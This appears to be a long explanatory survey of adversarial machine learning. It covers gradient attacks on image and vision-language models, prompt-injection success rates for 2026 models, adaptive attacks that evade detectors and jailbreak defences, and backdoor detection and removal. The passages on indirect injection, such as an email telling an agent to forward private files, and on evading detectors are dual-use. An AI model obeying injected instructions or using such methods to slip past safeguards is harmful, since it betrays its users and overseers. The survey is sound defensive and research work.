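The attacker runs PGD to lower L, as in a targeted attack on a classifier, but the target is a sentence instead of a label. If the target sentence has five tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1%, L is 23. Once PGD has raised each probability to 90%, L is 0.53 and the model writes the whole sentence 59% of the time.

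Attacks on audio work the same way. A typical speech recording stores 16,000 numbers per second, each between −32,768 and 32,767, so five seconds give the attacker 80,000 numbers to adjust. An L∞ budget limits the change to each number, as it does for pixels. Researchers had made adversarial inputs for speech recognisers by 2017, as Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*.

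### Attacks on open vision-language models

Changing each pixel by at most 1 or 2 brightness levels can make these models fail. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) reports tests on four models that match pictures with captions. Ten steps of PGD with a 2-level limit succeeded 55% to 86% of the time when the attacker had the target's weights, but only 5% to 24% of the time when the attacker made the picture using one of the other models. FGSM with the same limit roughly halved the accuracy of Inception v3 in 2016. The tasks differ too much to rank the models, but the newer ones show no obvious advantage.

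Models that write free text have the same weakness. In *PDA* (2026), the accuracy of undefended LLaVA models fell steadily as the PGD budget rose from 2 to 8 levels. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers attacks meant to spoil a model's description of a picture, with budgets from 0.002 to 0.005, or about 0.5 to 1.3 levels. The researchers set the top of that range where the differences between attacks became pronounced, which implies that the stronger attacks already did damage with changes of about one level. An attacker who had to save the picture as an ordinary image file would lose some of that precision to rounding.

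Vulnerability also varies a lot between models of similar size. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports targeted attacks that steer each picture towards another picked at random, which is a hard goal. The attacks succeeded more than 45% of the time at the larger budgets on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, a small IBM model, but only about 2% of the time at every budget on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision. Phi may be more robust, but a success rate that stays flat as the budget grows is also one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed, so an attack designed for Phi might do much better.

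### What happens as the model grows

Howe and colleagues ran the most systematic test of how model size affects vulnerability. They fine-tuned two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion), as text classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam. For each input, they used the token search by Zou and colleagues to look for ten extra tokens that would flip the label. They counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

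On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it worked better against a 6.7-billion-parameter model than against one with 124 million. When the task was to decide whether one word is longer than another, size made no difference. Results for Qwen2.5 were similarly mixed, with smaller differences between sizes. Accuracy on unaltered text did not predict vulnerability well either, since the smallest Pythia model classified at least 98% of unaltered emails correctly and the largest at least 99%.

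Size helped consistently in only one test, which gave harmful requests to the chat versions of Qwen2.5. The larger models were harder to push into answering. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training, since larger models learn more from each training example.

Their experiments with adversarial training support that explanation. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from normal data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought models of every size below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, but each round took so much more computation that the total was higher. Larger models also resisted attacks better when the extra tokens moved from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way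 through. No model reliably resisted attacks with the tokens at the start, a position the training had never included.

The attacker can respond by using more computation, which smoothly raised the success rate both before and after adversarial training. Before adversarial training, an attack on one spam email succeeded half the time when it used a millionth of the computation used to pretrain the model. Adversarial training that used 0.001% as much computation as pretraining reduced that success rate to under 10%.

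Howe and colleagues worked out how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate at each level of adversarial training. When they plotted this against the defender's computation on logarithmic axes, every curve had a slope below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, quadrupling the defender's computation only doubles the computation the attacker needs. The attacker therefore had the advantage at every model size tested. However, for the same relative amount of adversarial training, larger models took more computation to attack. If that trend continued, a large enough model would eventually take more computation to attack than to defend.

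That projection goes well beyond the data, which come from classifiers of up to about 12 billion parameters. It also compares the compute a defender spends once on training, which protects every input, with the compute the attacker in these experiments spends again on each input. That difference favours the defender against mass attacks but matters little to someone who wants one particular email to get through.

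### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning protects two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, against attacks. They turned to reasoning because an earlier study found that models with more pretraining computation did slightly worse on jailbreak tests. They did no adversarial training for the tasks they tested.

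In the main experiment, the prompt contained a maths problem and a marked passage that the model had to ignore. The attacker wrote the passage to make the model give one of three wrong answers: 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven. One attack filled the passage with many examples of the wrong behaviour. Adding examples raised its success rate, but for any fixed number of examples, the rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Attacks by an AI that learned from up to 25 failures followed the same pattern, as did instructions hidden in web pages. When the goal was the right answer times seven, a little more reasoning helped the attacker at first, because the model needed some working to produce the wrong answer.

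OpenAI holds the weights, so its researchers could also run a white-box attack. They used gradients to set the embeddings in the passage directly, without requiring them to match real tokens. This gives an attacker even more freedom than changing pixels does, since some of the embeddings grew to over 1,000 times the normal size. Longer reasoning still helped on nearly all the tasks, but an attacker who could add enough unrestricted embeddings succeeded almost every time.

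Longer reasoning didn't help in several cases:

- When the rules were vague, the AI attacker got past the model within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It rewrote harmful requests so that they sounded innocent. Zaremba and colleagues think many of the answers didn't break OpenAI's policy at all, and that the automatic grader was too strict.
- One prompt made o1-mini reason less than usual, which left it easier to attack, sometimes by more than 25 percentage points. The larger o1-preview resisted this much better.
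- When a model reasoned for far longer than normal on a particular input, attacks succeeded more often, not less. Such a model was often stuck in a loop that led nowhere.

Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference between the three levels in the middle. The highest level roughly doubled the attacker's work, a modest gain compared with the maths results. Each level produced only 20 successful prompts, so the averages are rough.

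*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that longer reasoning also makes small open models more robust if the attacker can't see it, but consistently makes them less robust if the attacker can read the intermediate steps. Each extra step can reveal something the model should withhold, even if its final answer is a refusal.

The evidence that longer reasoning protects models is weaker for images. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 on pictures that other researchers had altered, with a budget of 16 levels, to fool Google's Bard chatbot rather than o1. Accuracy rose with longer reasoning, but it also rose on the unaltered originals, so part of the gain did not come from resisting the attack. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that under white-box attacks on a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model, extra reasoning added little protection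 until the researchers made the image encoder more robust. That fits the transfer attacks by Nie and colleagues, which worked about as well on GPT-5.5 with heavy reasoning as with none. If an attack makes the encoder represent a bowl of fruit as a street market, longer reasoning won't recover the original content.

### Prompt injection is a different failure

Much of the published testing of 2026 models concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that a model reads. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the instructions arrive in material the model fetches while working for someone else. For example, a person might ask an AI agent to summarise their inbox, and one email might contain an instruction to forward private files to a stranger.

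Prompt injection usually needs no gradients, because the attacker can write the attack in ordinary language and see how the model responds. FGSM noise makes a model misread its input, whereas a model that falls for an injection in an email reads the email correctly but follows the attacker's instructions. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email as one long run of tokens, and has to learn in training which parts to follow. Prompt injection has no perturbation budget, so testers limit the number of attempts instead.

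The two methods can be combined. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) describes noise that carries an injected instruction into open models such as Qwen2-VL while the picture still looks normal. A filter that checks the picture for suspicious text would find none.

### Measured injection rates in 2026

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests in which people try to break AI models. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports on one in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and hijacked every model at least once. Gray Swan has since turned attacks from its contests into benchmarks that measure the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts.

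| Source of the figures | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 2.0%, Claude Mythos 5 2.6%, Claude Opus 4.8 5.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra 8.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 27.0% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |

The Anthropic figures come from Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and the OpenAI figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report the December results. The rows aren't comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in one and 27.0% in another, so GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% doesn't show that it is four times as easy to hijack as Opus 5.

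The gap within the December row is too large for such differences to matter. Nvidia's Nemotron and Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, are recent and capable models. Attackers still hijacked them in most scenarios, so capability alone doesn't make a model resistant. Gray Swan, which publishes these results on its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

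OpenAI's tests show a larger improvement than Gray Swan's. On indirect injections written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, the failure rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, an 18-fold drop. On Gray Swan's attacks, the drop was about threefold. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so the threefold drop is probably the better guide to attacks the model wasn't trained on.

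In a rough comparison within the GPT-5.6 family, which model size looks safer depends on the attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, the flagship model, and 2.94% on Luna, the smallest. On the benchmark that Schneier describes, Sol was the most robust of the family. Newer models aren't always more robust either. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted both of those models after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse.

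The setting can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results from attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 without extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and in 78.6% of scenarios at least one of 200 attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, a 17.8% success rate would make at least one success almost certain after 50 attempts, so about a fifth of the scenarios must have been much harder than the rest. Extra safeguards lowered that 78.6% only to 57.1%.

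Anthropic's safeguards did better on a later model. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without the safeguards and 0.5% with them. With the safeguards on and reasoning off, the rate was zero, so longer reasoning isn't always safer.

Attacks are sometimes harder outside a laboratory. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge to make an email assistant running Opus 4.6 leak a secret. The assistant had instructions never to reveal credentials because of an email, and all of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed. This result is consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.05% per attempt, if the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. Attackers could reach the assistant only by email, which gave them far fewer ways to influence it than a screen full of web pages would.

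### What outsiders can't test

None of these rates measures resistance to FGSM or PGD. A model could ignore every hostile email and still mistake an altered photo of a bowl of fruit for a street market. White-box tests need the weights, so outsiders can't run PGD directly on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The developers can, but OpenAI reports no such test for GPT-6 Astra. The card's vision section covers disallowed requests that combine text and pictures, and its robustness section covers jailbreaks and prompt injection. No robust accuracy appears to have been published for any of these models, at 8/255 or any other budget. The closest test is OpenAI's white-box attack on the o1 models, which altered embeddings in a text prompt. Zaremba and colleagues left gradient attacks on image inputs for later research.

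Transfer attacks set a lower limit on the success rate of white-box attacks, because an attacker with the weights can use any picture that a transfer attacker can make and then improve it. Nie and colleagues fooled GPT-5.4 with 77.2% of their pictures at a budget of 16 levels, so a white-box attack would succeed at least that often by the same loose standard. Only OpenAI can measure how much higher the white-box rate is and how it falls at smaller budgets.

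## Which defences work, and how much do they help?

The best-defended classifier on CIFAR-10 gets about 75% of images right when an attacker can shift every pixel by up to 8 levels, while an ordinary classifier gets almost none right. The defence protects mainly against the kind of change the model trained on, and it reduces accuracy somewhat on normal images.

According to NIST, only three classes of defence against altered inputs have held up under strong attacks: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Formal verification proves mathematically how a network behaves, but is hard to apply to large ones. Backdoors need different defences because the flaw is already inside the model.

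### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the worst version of each image that the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues write this as one problem inside another, with θ standing for the model's weights:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δⱼ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

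The inner problem is the attacker's, which FGSM and PGD solve approximately, and the outer problem is the developer's. If the developer could solve the inner problem exactly and bring the total loss close to zero, no perturbation within the budget would fool the model on the training images. PGD only approximates the solution, so training with it doesn't guarantee this.

One training step on CIFAR-10 went like this in 2017:

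1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Run PGD on each image against the current weights, from a random start, with seven steps of 2 levels and a budget of 8.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, still with the correct labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a little in the direction that lowers this loss, and fetch the next batch.

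The attack has to run again at every step because the weights have changed and the old perturbations are no longer the worst ones. Step 3 treats each perturbation as fixed, although it depends on the weights. By Danskin's theorem, this still lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a real network, so Mądry's team relied on experiments, in which the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

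Ordinary training gives positive weights for "cat" to the pixels in the faint texture that was one level brighter in cats and one level darker in dogs. In step 2, PGD pushes each of these pixels 8 levels against its weight, so the texture becomes 7 levels darker in cats and 7 levels brighter in dogs. The pixels now point to the wrong label, and step 4 lowers their weights until they are close to zero. A bold outline that makes some pixels 60 levels darker in cats still makes them 52 levels darker after the attack, so the model keeps using it.

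Small networks could not learn from PGD images, and some that had learned normally from unaltered images gave every image the same label. Larger networks could learn from PGD images, and they also resisted attackers who lacked their weights. The CIFAR-10 network was 64.2% accurate on PGD images computed on a separately trained copy, compared with 50.0% when the attacker used its own weights. It was 86.0% accurate on images computed on an undefended copy, almost the same as its 87.3% on unaltered photographs.

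### How far robust accuracy has risen

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores published models with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 of the leaderboard's adversarially trained models with ordinary classifiers. The table gives the most robust model for each test, with the 2017 network for comparison. Its scores differ slightly from those in the original paper.

| Test and budget | Model | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
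|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | Best on the leaderboard | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | Best on the leaderboard | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | Best on the leaderboard | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | Best on the leaderboard | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

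On CIFAR-10, an attacker could make the 2017 network misclassify about half of the images it otherwise got right. For the best model, that share is about a fifth. The ImageNet figure looks similar, but the attacker's budget there is half the size. Defences are much further behind on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of tiny photographs in 100 classes. These are the best figures available, but the newest model on the leaderboard in July 2026 dated from 2024.

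Much of the progress came from more data and computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained classifiers of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so generative models made the rest. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack, which in its simplest form is

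L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the model and the dataset grow. E stays, however much anyone spends.

According to the formula, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same computation on more images, beat it by about one point. The team's largest run reached 73.71%, about three points above the previous record. The leaderboard's current best model, at 75.28%, uses the same network design with a further adjustment after training.

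Extending the formula gives a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching it would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs that were then standard in data centres. Their record run used a little over 10^21 operations. A projection across that many orders of magnitude is only a rough guide, but it is strong evidence that enlarging the existing method won't solve even this small problem.

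Part of the ceiling comes from the test itself. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best model, and they often mislabelled them too. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their average score would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had removed the original object or drawn a recognisable object of another class. Excluding these raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. A change of 8 levels is hard to see when it exploits the quirks of an ordinary network, but a robust network ignores most of those quirks, so the attack has to change features that people also use to recognise objects. Three people judging 32 × 32 pixel images is a small sample, but the invalid images the team published are easy to confirm by eye.

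### A guarantee that no new attack can break

A robust accuracy score can fall whenever someone devises a better attack. Randomised smoothing avoids this for changes measured by the L2 norm. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with an L2 size below R can change that label, where

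R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the strength of the noise on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. The most common label has a probability of at least p_A on a noisy copy, and every other label has at most p_B. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels noisy copies of a photograph "cat" at least 99% of the time. Every other label then has a probability of at most 1%, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326. The radius is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16.

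The proof works because an attacker can only move the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. If the move is short compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the votes can't change much. In the worst case, a move of length d lowers the share of "cat" votes to Φ(2.326 − d/σ). A move of 0.5 leaves "cat" with at least 91% of the votes, but a move of 1.16 can cut its share to 50%, where another label could win. The proof doesn't depend on the network's design, so it applies to networks of any size.

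Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from a large sample, often 100,000 noisy copies. The guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong, which the defender chooses. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if the model labels all 100,000 copies "cat", the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 1.9 when σ is 0.5. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) lists results on handwritten digits within this limit. With σ at 0.5, plain smoothing certified 23.8% of digits at a radius of 1.5 and none at 1.75.

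More noise extends the certified radius but hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, Cohen's classifier certified 49% of photographs at a radius of 0.5. At a radius of 3.0, it needed four times as much noise and certified 12%, and its accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 67% to 44%.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, recovered much of this loss without training any models. They passed each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, and then through an ordinary classifier. This certified 71.1% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5 and 54.3% at 1.0. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was 82.8% and 77.1% at those settings, compared with 88.6% for the classifier alone. Certifying one photograph took 10,000 noisy copies at about 1.5 seconds each, or roughly four hours on one data-centre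 GPU. Predicting a label without certifying it takes far fewer copies.

The guarantee leaves out a good deal:

- **Other kinds of change.** A radius of 1.16 is 297 brightness levels in total. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a standard ImageNet input, it allows a change of less than one level each. The usual budget of 8 levels per number has an L2 size of about 12, ten times the certified radius. Patches and rotations are typically well outside it too.
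- **Correctness.** The certificate means that the label is stable. A classifier can be stably wrong.
- **Free text.** The theorem concerns a choice from a fixed list of labels, so it doesn't directly cover a chatbot's written answer.

Formal verification can check exactly whether a model withstands every perturbation within an L∞ budget. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported that exact methods had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. Newer tools handle larger networks, but NIST still lists their scale, the computation they need and the types of operation they support as limits.

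### Filters, detectors and attackers who know about them

An input filter blurs, compresses or cleans an image before it reaches the model. A detector is a second model that tries to flag altered inputs. Both appeal to developers because they don't require changes to the main model, and both tend to work well against attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 perturbations within the budget fool a classifier and a detector flags 990 of them. An attacker who ignores the detector will usually hit one of the 990, and the designers will report 99% detection. An attacker who knows about it searches for the other ten. If D is the detector's suspicion score, the attacker uses PGD to maximise

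L(x + δ, y) − c·D(x + δ)

where the constant c sets how much weight to give to escaping detection. The detector is usually a neural network, so it has a gradient that PGD can follow. NIST cites a proof by Florian Tramèr that detecting adversarial inputs is as hard a problem as classifying them correctly, so adding a detector doesn't turn a hard problem into an easy one.

Attackers can learn about a defence from a paper, published code or probing the service, and choose an attack after it is in place. So a test with fixed attacks measures how well the defence handles attackers who don't adapt to it. Athalye and colleagues therefore want designers to finish with an adaptive attack, one built to beat that particular defence.

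Most published defences that researchers have tested with tailored attacks have failed. NIST lists one study that got past ten detectors and another that broke 13 defences, and Athalye and colleagues broke or weakened seven of the nine they examined. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports similar results for language models. Its attacks bypassed 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of the 12. Some defences fail even against attacks that aren't tailored to them. In late 2020, RobustBench listed four published defences with 89% to 94% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and between 0% and 1.4% under AutoAttack.

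These counts of broken defences may be too high if researchers choose to attack defences that look weak. But Athalye's team selected defences by where they were published and the claims made for them, and still broke most of them. Buyers should put little trust in a defence that has been tested only by its own designers using standard attacks.

### Finding and removing backdoors

Adversarial training isn't designed to remove backdoors. A trigger such as a bright pixel in the corner of a digit image is far outside an 8-level budget, so PGD won't generate it during training. Defenders can instead search the data for poisoned examples, search the finished model for the trigger, or try to train the backdoor away.

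Searching the training data works because poisoned examples often produce unusual internal values in the network. If an attacker has relabelled digits with a lit corner as 7s, the network's internal values for images labelled 7 will tend to form two groups, one for real 7s and one for the rest. Poisoned examples are easier to find when they make up a large share of the data, but the 250 poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. NIST also reports that some of these methods failed on malware classifiers when the poisoned files had correct labels.

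Searching a model for a backdoor uses nearly the same method as finding a universal trigger. For each label, the scanner looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to every image. On the backdoored digit classifier, most labels would need a pattern covering many pixels, while the label 7 would need only one. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor and shows roughly what the trigger looks like. Neural Cleanse was the first tool of this kind. Most such tools assume a fixed pattern in a fixed place, so they can miss a trigger that moves or changes with the image. Researchers have mainly tested them on image classifiers. Language models are even harder to scan because the hidden behaviour could be anything the model can write, so there is no short list of labels to check.

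There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that defences can detect every backdoor. NIST cites a proof that, without assumptions about the attack, it is impossible to tell a backdoor from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data. In experiments by Wallace and colleagues, for example, the word "nobody" made models answer "contradicts", as a planted trigger would, but the effect came from ordinary training text. NIST also describes mathematical work on undetectable backdoors, though it is unclear whether attackers could use them in practice.

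To remove a backdoor, developers usually prune suspicious neurons or fine-tune the model on clean data, with uneven results. The road-sign backdoor planted by Gu and colleagues survived retraining in a weaker form, and some newer backdoors are designed to survive retraining of a network's last layers. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, certain clean data made the backdoor appear. Developers should retest a cleaned model in the form they plan to use. NIST cites a language model that seemed harmless until its weights were rounded to a lower precision, a common way to save memory.

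Controlling the training data prevents some attacks. Developers can restrict who may edit a dataset and store a cryptographic fingerprint of every file to detect any later change. Fingerprints are useful because many large datasets are lists of links to other people's servers, where the content can change after someone has compiled the list. A fingerprint does not protect against a document that was already poisoned when the developer first fetched it.

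One family of methods offers a guarantee against poisoned examples. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on the label. A poisoned example can affect only the model whose part contains it. With 50 poisoned examples, an attacker can change at most 50 votes, so a label that leads by more than 100 votes is safe. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, a label would need a lead of more than 500 votes, and therefore more than 500 models. Training that many is feasible for small classifiers but not for large language models.

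### Limits outside the model

Current defences against prompt injection are incomplete, so NIST suggests that designers may build systems assuming that some attacks will succeed. The aim is then to slow attacks and limit the damage.

Withholding scores and limiting queries may slow attackers less than the label-only attacks on Inception v3 suggest, because those attacks had to make the model output a randomly chosen label. NIST says that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier, which would take at most about 17 minutes at one query per second.

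Limited permissions help even when an attack works. For example, an email might tell an assistant that summarises an inbox to forward private files. A designer can split the assistant's work between two models. The first reads the emails but can't send anything, and it passes on only a sender, a date and a category from a fixed list. The second can send messages but sees only those three items. A hostile email can still make the first model choose the wrong category, but it can't pass an instruction to the model that could act on it. The drawback is that the assistant can't answer questions about what an email says.

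A second source of information helps if the attacker can't tamper with both. A sticker on a stop sign fools a car's camera without changing the car's map, and the car can slow down when the two disagree. If an attack gets past the camera 20% of the time and past an independent check 10% of the time, it gets past both 2% of the time. If everything that fools the second check also fools the camera, it gets past both 10% of the time. Two AI models that look at the same picture are a weak defence, since the pictures made by Nie and colleagues fooled models from several companies most of the time.

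Giving a model several kinds of input doesn't replace checking them against each other. NIST reports that a model trained on clean data doesn't seem to become more robust just because it receives both pictures and text, and an attack on only one of them can succeed. Researchers have also built attacks that alter several kinds of input at once.

Human reviewers are a good check on subtle image attacks, since someone looking at an altered photo of a bowl of fruit still sees fruit. But companies often send reviewers only the cases where the model is unsure, and adversarial inputs often produce confident mistakes, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with FGSM. Choosing cases by the stakes, such as the size of a payment, catches attacks that a confidence threshold would let through.

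### What the defences cost

Adversarially trained models make more mistakes on normal inputs. Bunzel found that on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 they were on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. About half of the 184 comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Counting only the exact matches narrows the CIFAR-100 gap to 14.0 points. The gaps have shrunk over time. Newly published robust models averaged 62.56% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs in 2019 and 77.35% in 2024.

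Whether a robust model is worth its lower accuracy on normal images depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model classifies 99.5% of normal images correctly and, under a strong attack, presumably none. The best robust model classifies 93.6% of normal images and 75.28% of attacked images correctly. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust model is the better choice only when more than about 7% of inputs are attacks. If a mistake caused by an attacker is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 1 input in 1,300. A photo-sorting app is unlikely to reach either threshold, but a system that checks identity documents could easily pass the second.

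Training against a ten-step attack also makes each training step take about nine times as much computation, according to Bartoldson and colleagues, before counting the extra data and larger networks that robustness needs. Training against FGSM takes much less computation, but robustness can collapse without warning, and a developer who tracks only normal accuracy would not notice. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that CIFAR-10 networks trained on FGSM images with a budget of 16 levels kept 74.61% accuracy on unaltered images but had a robust accuracy of 0.00%.

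*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a one-step method that collapsed in about half of its runs without a safeguard and in none of four runs with one. With the safeguard, its robust accuracy at 8 levels was 50.44%, compared with 50.51% for a multi-step method under the same attack. This result is for a small network and is well below the 75% record.

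Protection against one kind of change often doesn't carry over to another. Accuracy holds up for budgets smaller than the one used in training, but Mądry and colleagues saw it drop sharply on handwritten digits soon after the budget passed the training value of 0.3. Large changes to a few pixels are a bigger problem. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand small changes to every pixel. When the attacker could change any 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels by any amount, the network's accuracy fell to about 5%. Developers can train against several kinds of change, but each makes training more expensive, and NIST warns that for models that take pictures, sound and text together, the number of combinations may make adversarial training prohibitively expensive.

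## How often have attackers used such inputs against systems in use?

Researchers have used gradient-based attacks against cars, email filters and cloud services. Criminals have also fooled AI systems, sometimes for millions of dollars, but in the documented cases they used wigs, edited logos and hidden text, and no public report shows them using gradients.

Most tests of FGSM and PGD are laboratory attacks, in which researchers attack a model they set up themselves. In a demonstration, people attack a product on sale or a live service without meaning harm, as Nie and colleagues did when they sent altered pictures to GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6. Only hostile use shows which attacks people with something to gain consider worth the effort.

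### Early demonstrations

In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames that made face-recognition networks mistake the wearer for someone else. By 2018 another team had designed stickers that made sign-reading models misread stop signs. The glasses and stickers were real objects, but these were laboratory attacks because both teams used gradients and worked mainly with research models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six attacks from 2017 to 2024 that used printed patches or posters on traffic signs. Researchers had tested only two of the six on a commercial car, and each of those on a single car model.

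*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports an early test in real driving. Researchers without access to the car's model printed speed-limit signs with alterations designed to be hard for people to notice, and the signs consistently fooled the car's camera system. The researchers describe this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier.

Other demonstrations appear in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. PromptRiskDB's *Evade AI Model* reproduces the ATLAS cases that involve evasion. In 2019 researchers at the security company Skylight found a string of text that got malicious files past Cylance's AI malware detector when added to the end of them. The string worked like a universal trigger, but the researchers found it without using gradients. According to *You Don't Need Robust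 Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025), an attacker could work out which strings to add by reverse-engineering the product's built-in list of trusted programs.

Some demonstrations followed the methods in research papers. Researchers evaded Proofpoint's email filter by building a copy of its model and applying what they learned to the live system. Microsoft's red team, whose job is to attack the company's own services, used white-box optimisation against an internal Azure service. The team had the target model and its data, which few outsiders would have. It computed the adversarial inputs offline, then replayed them against the live system. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) showed that changing a few bytes in a file was enough to defeat a detector in production.

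### Stickers on stop signs, tested on four cars

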